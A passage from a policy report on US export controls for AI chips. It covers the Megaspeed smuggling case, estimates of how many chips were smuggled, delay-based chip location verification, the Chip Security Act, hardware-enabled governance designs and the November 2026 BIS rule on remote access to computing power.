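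Stopping the supply also proved difficult. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the investigation to 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected it with Singaporean police. Yet that November, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stanciuc, Malaysian customs data showed at least 17,544 more GB300 chips arriving for the company, worth roughly $787 million.

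Nvidia says its ban on Megaspeed remains in force and Commerce has allowed it to send parts and replacement components. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that large shipments to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, continued for eight months after the ban, through third parties or from Nvidia itself. A supplier's ban works only if it covers the customer's affiliates and binds every server builder and distributor that sells the supplier's chips.

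Ownership screening has also been largely inconclusive. Nvidia described Megaspeed as wholly owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. That finding is too tentative to justify refusing a customer, but it would have given an exporter good reason to ask more questions.

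Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was no evidence of illegal transfers and that it complied with all applicable export rules, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. In November 2026 it added that it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to count its chips. The US agencies announced no charges in their statement of 17 November. Singapore was still investigating the company and six individuals, and Malaysia was checking whether any chips had left the country unlawfully. Malaysia's trade ministry said its routine visits to Speedmatrix's data centres did not amount to clearance.

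### What BIS can afford to check

BIS would have to carry out or supervise most of these checks, and Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027. That is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment, and it has to pay for work on every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Avellar and Grunewald think even this amount would not fully make up the shortfall.

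BIS also had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in the early 2020s. If each could make 50 visits a year, they would make about 600 in total, for all controlled goods in all countries.

BIS could stretch its budget by accrediting private auditors to review documents, conduct inspections and submit reports through an online platform. No such system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would need to repeat some inspections itself and remove auditors who missed obvious problems.

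The joint statement defends the government's record, reporting charges against 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, and saying that BIS's penalties have reached new highs. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. The dates give her some support, since at least four months passed between the opening of the investigation and the request for Nvidia's records. Prosecutions can deter others, but they recover few chips that have already reached China.

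### Estimating how much got through

Court cases and news reports cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed. Epoch AI tried to estimate the total through the end of 2025 in two ways, by counting chips that left legitimate supply chains and by estimating sales in China's grey market. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two results should agree.

Epoch AI's diversion count starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 282,000 H100s. The alleged Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of the total in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces the count because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Super Micro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it allows for the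 possibility that none of the missing chips did.

Next, it divides the reduced count by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that ends up in a public case. The median estimate of that rate is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its 90% range is 10% to 80% in the main text, but 10% to 60% in a note. The result is about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

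The detection rate matters most in this calculation. Suppose, as an invented figure, that confirmed cases involve 150,000 chips. The total would be about 190,000 (150,000 / 0.8) if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Smuggling would be a secondary source of chips for China at the low end of this range and a main source at the high end. Nobody has good evidence of the true rate, and tax evasion is a loose analogy for an international trade in large, traceable servers.

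The resale estimate avoids this problem by using evidence about the sellers. Smugglers have to be somewhat visible to find customers. Fortune (2026) describes an alleged draft pitch, sent over a Chinese messaging app in March 2024, that sought partners to help move Nvidia chips to buyers in China. Selling such chips within China is not illegal, and reporters have found dozens of vendors there.

To estimate how many chips were smuggled, Epoch AI first multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and, for most of the period, sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per vendor. It raises that upper limit for April to July 2025, when the US government was restricting the H20 and one reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. For example, 75 vendors with sales of 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI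 assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, so it divides by 0.82, which raises the example to about 146,000. The full calculation gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. It averages the two results, giving more weight to the diversion count because that count is based on specific cases. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

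That interval is narrower than either of the originals, and probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces the spread because their errors tend to cancel, but both of these estimates depend on the same small group of indictments and press investigations. If reporters have missed a large private channel, both will be too low.

The median estimate of smuggled computing power would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI compares it to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. At the upper end of the estimate, more than half of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled in.

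### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, had earlier estimated smuggling in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, used that figure as the starting point for an estimate of 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own:

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Total H100-equivalents, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
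| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The chip counts are fairly close, but the totals differ more because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved newer chips. It thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

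C4ADS, by contrast, counted only what it could document. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts and through uncredentialed suppliers. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At the average price in the government records, about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain roughly 450 chips.

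That is about 500 chips in total, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records. It would have missed any shipment declared as generic computer parts, as Hao Global's allegedly were.

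## Verifying a chip's location from a distance

Delay-based location verification calculates how far away a chip could be without anyone having to visit the data centre. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay gives the maximum distance between the server and the chip. A smuggler can forge shipping papers and fill racks with dummy servers, but cannot get a signal past that speed limit.

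### How a reply time limits the distance

Advanced AI chips already contain a secret cryptographic key, different for each chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip. Engineers call this kind of proof attestation. The method that Avellar and Grunewald describe works roughly as follows:

1. The owner registers the chip at an address.
2. A trusted server near that address, called a landmark, generates a random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and notes the time.
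3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
4. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key.
5. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance and compares it with the registered address.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise someone could record one reply, move the chip to another country and leave a computer behind to replay the recording.

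The maximum distance *d* is:

d ≤ v(RTT − t) / 2

Here *RTT* is the round-trip time, *t* is the time the chip takes to produce the signature, and *v* is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light in a vacuum covers 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of up to 150 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100 km.

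A landmark in Singapore is roughly 1,950 km from the island province of Hainan, the nearest part of mainland China apart from small islands in the South China Sea. To rule out China, the reply must arrive within 13 milliseconds at the vacuum speed (1,950 / 150), or 19.5 milliseconds at the fibre speed, not counting the time for signing. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur replies in 8 milliseconds, of which signing takes 1, the reply shows that the chip is within 1,050 km of the landmark at the vacuum speed. This rules out China but not Jakarta.

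The speed of light in a vacuum is the safer choice. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an attacker could use private fibre lines and fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. Microwave links are even faster and come close to the vacuum speed. No link can exceed that speed, so a verifier who uses it in the formula can't be fooled this way, but has to demand faster replies. The verifier also has to avoid setting *t* too high. If it allows 5 milliseconds for signing and an attacker can sign in 1, the chip can be up to 600 km further away than the formula gives.

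A slow reply does not show that a chip is far away. Network equipment may have held the message in a queue or sent it by an indirect route, and the chip's owner can add any amount of delay. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the landmark, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Beijing. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is in China. Officials have to treat a chip that replies slowly as unverified and investigate it another way.

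### Trials on working chips

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a demonstration on H100 chips succeeded using servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how precisely such timing can locate a machine. They rented Nvidia chips from cloud providers and timed connections to them from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes at known locations. Each reply time gives a circle around a probe, and the machine must be where all the circles overlap. With 167 probes, they placed a V100, an older data-centre chip, within 270 km of its declared site. In a separate test, 169 probes replied, and 168 of them placed a B200 within 44 km of its declared data centre.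 Both tests rejected all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

The difference in precision came mainly from the nearest probe. The one closest to the B200 had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which at the fibre speed gives a circle with a radius of 79 km. The tightest circle around the V100 had a radius of 298 km. In another test, on a machine in Sofia, the researchers got replies from only 30 of 48 fixed points, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

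The researchers had to discard the 169th probe in the B200 test because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered location, which was probably wrong. Landmarks used to enforce export controls would need better protection against such errors and against deliberate interference, because anyone who controls a landmark can report any delay they want.

These results come from cooperative hosts. The probes also timed replies from the host computer rather than a signature from the chip, so the tests do not show whether a nearby computer could answer for a distant chip.

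### Stored keys and fingerprints

A computer without the chip's key would have to forward each challenge to the real chip, and the extra distance would add a detectable delay. But an attacker who extracted the key could put it on a small computer in Malaysia, which could sign every challenge on time while the chip worked in Shanghai.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia's system for protecting these keys was not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Such an attacker might read a key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. Every key is different, so they would have to repeat the work for each chip, which makes this a threat more from well-equipped laboratories than from ordinary smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for delay-based verification therefore seems generous unless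 the keys are secure.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach it varies from chip to chip, so a record of many races works as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, and every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send the chip a seed it had not used before and compare the resulting fingerprint with the stored one.

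They tested the program on 24 rented H200s, with ten runs per chip for each of two seeds (480 runs in total). Eight of every ten runs served as the stored record and the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the check twice and used the better match, they identified the right chip every time (95% interval 98.5% to 100%).

The main difficulty is that a run takes about 2.9 seconds, more than 200 times as long as the 13 milliseconds allowed in the Singapore example. An attacker who made the chip finish 1% sooner would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 4,000 km of extra distance. Tee and Happel recognise that an attacker might speed up the program or simulate the chip, and say researchers would have to try such attacks before anyone relied on the method. They also have yet to show that fingerprints stay the same as a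 chip ages, changes temperature or travels.

### Chips that do not reply

A chip can't reply to a landmark server's challenge while it is in a shipping container or in a Chinese data centre with no outside connection. Smugglers often divert chips before any data centre receives them. An honest owner's spare chip in storage can't reply either, so a missing reply doesn't show that a chip has been smuggled.

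BIS or the manufacturer would need a register of every chip sold and a deadline for each chip's first reply before it could treat a missing reply as a warning. A 60-day deadline, for example, might have raised an alarm about the rack of Blackwell chips months before it turned up in Shanghai in November 2026, since Gigabyte had shipped it in late 2025. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro indictment would also have failed the check, because they had no keys to sign a reply with.

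Deadlines also produce false alarms. Suppose landmarks check a million chips once a week, and 0.1% of them fail to reply because of repairs or network faults. That makes 1,000 failures a week, far more than BIS's dozen or so officers abroad could investigate in person. Repeating the check would clear most alarms caused by brief faults, but if a whole data centre lost its connection, thousands of chips would fail together.

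Landmarks also have to be close to the chips. Bangkok is about 1,430 km from Singapore, so a round trip would take 14.3 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight fibre cable. That is over the 13-millisecond limit, so a landmark in Singapore could not show that a chip in Bangkok is outside China. A landmark in Bangkok could, but it would be only about 830 km from China, so the reply would have to arrive within 5.5 milliseconds. For a landmark in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, the limit would be one millisecond.

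The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Developing the firmware, the chip's built-in software, would add less than $1 million. Nvidia could easily afford this, so cost is probably the weakest objection to trying the method.

Even a perfect check would only establish where the chip is. It cannot detect a Chinese company renting that chip over the internet.

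### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a version of this method into Fleet Intelligence, software it introduced in 2025. A data centre operator installs a program that reports on the health of its chips, including their power use, temperature and faults. The program can also estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

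According to Nvidia, the software supports three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offers attestation only on the newer two. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so an operator could more easily submit false reports about them.

The software was optional at first. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol their chips to be official partners, a status that brings preferential access to new chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". They will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls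 and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the requirement covers "some" of these companies.

Nvidia has not announced when the obligation starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed an enforcement procedure. The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025.

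Operators also control much of the information, because by default they do not have to share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government. An Nvidia spokesman has said that regulators who wanted data would contact users directly. An honest cloud company could use the software to clear itself of suspicion quickly, but a shell company that buys chips to resell them has no reason to install it and may not count as a neocloud. Nvidia could make enrolment a condition of every large sale, but its announcement did not include this requirement.

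### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification a legal requirement. The original U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The bill has since become more flexible. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a draft dated 28 June by the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, allows a longer timetable:

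| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| Two years, then yearly for three more | Report on whether stronger mechanisms are needed |

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the final rule would be due a year later. Congressional leaders had not released the version for the defence bill by early December, so these details may have changed.

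The June draft would require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. The permitted mechanisms include:

- timing a chip's replies to landmark servers
- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable.

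Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Amazon might have to certify its inventory in Malaysia, while a local competitor had to install location software. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has described the act as tagging every chip that leaves the United States so that officials can tell which country it goes to. The June draft requires less, because it accepts audits in place of electronic checks.

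The final rule also "may", but need not, require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first have a reasonable time to repair the mechanism or repeat the check, which should reduce false alarms but would also give a smuggler time to move the chips.

Another provision, which may matter more, would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips to supply that information. The record would make it possible to notice chips that never reply, and would help inspectors and anyone making random return requests.

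Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips that the rules don't cover. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

The draft does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips or any mechanism that limits what a chip can do, such as a kill switch. It also does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, which leaves open the route used in Operation Gatekeeper, where the scheme began with a domestic sale. The act would help in such a case only if manufacturers installed the same software on the chips they sell domestically.

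### Industry objections and fears of backdoors

Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill. They called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. The June 2026 draft partly meets this request by requiring Commerce to assess cost and feasibility and consult industry before it writes the rule, though the assessment would still come after Congress had passed the law.

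Critics of the original bill also argued that 180 days was too short, since major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie, a computing security researcher at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, so a software update would be enough. By one estimate, the system could be ready in six months. This reply is persuasive for chips with working attestation, and Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case by requiring some customers to use similar software.

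The objection about foreign customers is harder to dismiss. A buyer abroad may worry about a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system that lets someone read data or take control, or about a kill switch, which lets someone disable the chip remotely. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this, and PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes the company as saying its chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

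A signed reply to a random number requires neither of these features, and the landmark doesn't need to see any of the customer's data. Nvidia has also published the Fleet Intelligence program's source code so that operators can check what it collects, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. However, customers who read that code still have to trust the chip's firmware. The program also collects far more than location, including how busy each chip is and how much power it draws, and an observer might use this data to work out when a company was training a large model.

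*The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates the protection, at least in the June draft. The relevant clause provides only that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a similar mechanism, or any mechanism that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. Another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers under export law untouched. A foreign buyer could reasonably conclude that, although the act does not threaten its chips, it would not protect them from a later rule.

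The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* raises a different concern. Any software that runs on thousands of valuable chips and communicates with outside servers is a possible target, and hackers might exploit a flaw in it to get into data centres in allied countries. The risk depends heavily on the design, since a small piece of firmware that only signs random numbers leaves much less room for flaws than a full monitoring program.

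For now, Huawei's small output limits how many distrustful buyers could switch to its chips. The risk to American sales would grow as Chinese production increased, or if the US government began to talk about disabling chips as well as locating them.

### Chips that enforce rules

A diverted chip keeps working even after it fails a location check, so some researchers propose hardware that would limit what a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one option, called offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, wherever it was and whether or not it had a network connection.

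*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that all data and instructions must pass through. This "guarantee processor" can sign statements about what the chip is doing. It can optionally enforce rules, for example by stopping the chip unless it is verifiably near a trusted landmark, or by requiring a licence for computations above a certain size. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

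Errors do more harm when enforcement is automatic. If a landmark fails in an ordinary location scheme, officials get a list of chips to investigate. If the chips had to reach the landmark to run, the same failure could shut down a data centre that had followed the rules.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such controls might let the United States sell chips more freely, because it could deactivate any that turned up in a forbidden country. They concede that governments would need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing export controls, and that careless designs could make surveillance easier.

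The hardware does not exist yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated on-chip metering, the kind of monitoring FlexHEG would do, as still needing research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. On that estimate, work that started in April 2026 would have a broad effect between late 2031 and 2034. It would not affect the millions of chips already sold. Nobody has published how much passing all data through a second processor would slow the chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure.

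An alternative design would spread 10,000 small licence-checking circuits across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but each would sit on the chip's surface without a protective enclosure. Ansari argues that governments should not expect any design to be impossible to break. It may be enough that a break-in leaves evidence, as with nuclear inspectors' seals, provided that inspectors can examine the chip.

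The most contentious choice is who sets the rules. Petrie and colleagues consider arrangements that range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. An owner with that power could use the processor to prove to others, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size, without letting anyone else control the chip. If the US government held the power alone, it could disable chips abroad, as Chinese officials fear. It might not need to send a command, because under one option in the proposal, a chip stops working unless it receives a firmware update every three months or so, and a government that controlled the updates could withhold one.

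Sharing control among states would reduce that danger but not remove it. Suppose five states share control and any three can change the rules. No single state could then shut down another's chips, but three could act together against the other two. If all five had to agree, any one could block an urgent security fix. Petrie and colleagues also discuss a list of permitted uses that later rules could not block. Hospitals and banks could then rely on the chips even during disputes between governments.

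Every state involved would also have to trust the hardware. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that any government can inspect it. A factory could still build something different from the published design, so they add that the supply chain for the enclosures and processors would need monitoring that satisfies every party.

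## Screening those who rent computing power

A company in Shenzhen can rent the full computing power of a chip that stays in Malaysia, and until November 2026 US export rules appeared to allow this.

### Why renting fell outside the controls

Export law was written for things that cross borders, such as machines, software and technical plans. In January 2009 BIS advised that the law did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

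This mattered little until BIS began to restrict the chips themselves. The October 2023 rule covered chips exported to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it also said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such rentals, according to National Law Review.

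Chinese companies used this opening heavily. Large Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. The figure covers only one state and probably includes servers without AI chips, because data-centre capacity usually means space and electricity. But it shows how much Johor's operators would lose if these customers had to leave.

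### Applying the November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts these rentals by controlling shipments of the chips they run on. Anyone sending advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A restricted company is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries on the list.

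The seller has to apply if it knows about the rentals when it ships the chips. If the data centre starts them later, its operator has to apply, even if another company imported the chips. An operator would therefore need to do roughly the following:

1. Identify each customer and trace its ownership up to the ultimate parent.
2. Ask whether the customer is working for, or supplying models to, a restricted company.
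3. Work out which of its sites are linked closely enough to count as one.
4. Add up the TPP that restricted companies can use across those sites, directly or through others.
5. If the total is above 12 million, get a licence or reduce the rentals.
6. Keep records of the checks, and repeat them when a customer, its owner or its work changes.

Suppose an operator in Johor has two linked sites and three customers:

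| Customer | Chips rented | Connection to a restricted company | TPP counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean online shop | 300 H100s | Its parent is in Hangzhou | 4.75 million |
| Malaysian start-up | 200 B200s | It trains a model for a company in Shenzhen | 7.20 million |
| Japanese bank | 1,000 H100s | None | 0 |
| Total | | | 11.95 million |

The operator is just below the threshold, but would exceed it by renting four more H100s to the shop. TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental makes no difference. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold (12,000,000 / 15,832), whether they are rented for a day or a year, or 334 of the newer B200s.

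At the earlier estimate of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 758 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new rule affects much smaller operations.

### Owners, intermediaries and linked sites

Lawyers disagree about how far the ownership test goes. Most say the licence requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as also covering companies owned or controlled by people or organisations in the restricted countries. The rule does direct data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control, partly to catch Chinese companies that restructure or spin off a business to avoid the test. An operator with a customer in Singapore whose largest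 shareholder is Chinese would be wise to ask BIS before leaving that customer out of the total.

Indirect customers are harder to find. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the control covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. In the example, the operator would learn about the company in Shenzhen only if the start-up disclosed it or the operator asked. The clause about providing models could also cover a lot of ordinary business. If it is read literally, an Indian developer that sold one model to a Chinese bank might bring its whole rented cluster into the count.

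Sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve restricted companies from the rest. That would make the total easier to prove, but it would leave operators less freedom to keep chips busy by moving work between sites.

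The rule applies whatever the operator's nationality. Amazon, for example, can import chips into Malaysia without a licence under the exemption for American companies, but it still needs one if it rents more than 12 million TPP there to restricted companies. The rule covers only exported chips, so by its terms it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a Virginia data centre, as National Law Review points out. US officials can at least inspect an American data centre and demand its records more easily than they could with one in Johor, Malaysia.

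### What counts as knowledge

Under US export rules, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true. Under the new rule, BIS expects a chip seller to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, and to be able to give BIS that information. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

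This presumption should make self-blinding less attractive, because a seller gains nothing by not asking. It also gives data centre operators a commercial reason to screen their customers, since operators with poor records may be unable to buy chips. But sellers could still receive false answers, for example if a data centre passes on convincing ownership papers that a customer has forged.

Sellers who ship chips without a licence must also tell the recipient that switching to a restricted use later requires BIS's permission, according to National Law Review. That makes it harder for an operator to claim that it did not know the rule. BIS can also notify a company directly that it needs a licence for particular items or customers, which leaves no doubt that the company knew.

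### Existing customers and the 90-day period

Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence. Those that continue supplying these companies without a licence after 17 February 2027 "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no general licence exceptions.

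The clause could decide whether a data centre keeps its largest customers, but it is vague. A&O Shearman note that it does not define "significant volume", though they think it reasonable to expect the 12 million threshold to apply. The deadline is also for obtaining a licence, so meeting it depends on how fast BIS works. Public comments close on 19 January 2027, which would give BIS about four weeks to answer objections before the period ends.

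BIS also says that many of these rentals were already illegal. In its view, the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered exports to a data centre where a restricted company had remote use of more than 50% of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

An operator has to check both tests because they can give opposite results. A restricted company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s has 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but it has 60% of the centre's computing power. One that rents 1,000 of a centre's 10,000 H100s is above the threshold but has only 10% of the computing power.

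Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about past deployments can be contested. Companies had read BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 as permission to rent out chips, and it would be harsh to punish them for relying on it. A seller who knew that a Chinese company had arranged the whole purchase and would be the only user has a weaker defence, because the arrangement looks much more like buying chips through an intermediary.

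### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed for computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. Companies that use this exception must report the arrangement to BIS.

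BIS reasons that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can do either kind of work. If the Singaporean shop in the example used its 300 H100s for recommendations by day and fine-tuned a chatbot on them at night, it would no longer qualify, but the operator might not notice. Developers also increasingly build recommenders from the same kind of network as language models, which makes the two harder to tell apart from outside.

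### What fits under the threshold

The limit is low enough to rule out a frontier training run at a single provider. At 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, 758 H100s supply about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would take these chips about two years, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than ten years.

Smaller projects are still possible. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 757 chips of similar speed could supply in five months. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes 240 H100s for a week, which is well within the limit. A restricted company could also download an open-weight model of that size and serve it on 757 H100s to roughly 3 to 13 million people, assuming each generated 10,000 tokens a day and the chips ran at 10% to 40% of their peak rate.

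The threshold will also permit more capable models over time. If the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the lowest of the main estimates, then training a model to match GPT-4 will take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. 757 H100s could do that in about a month.

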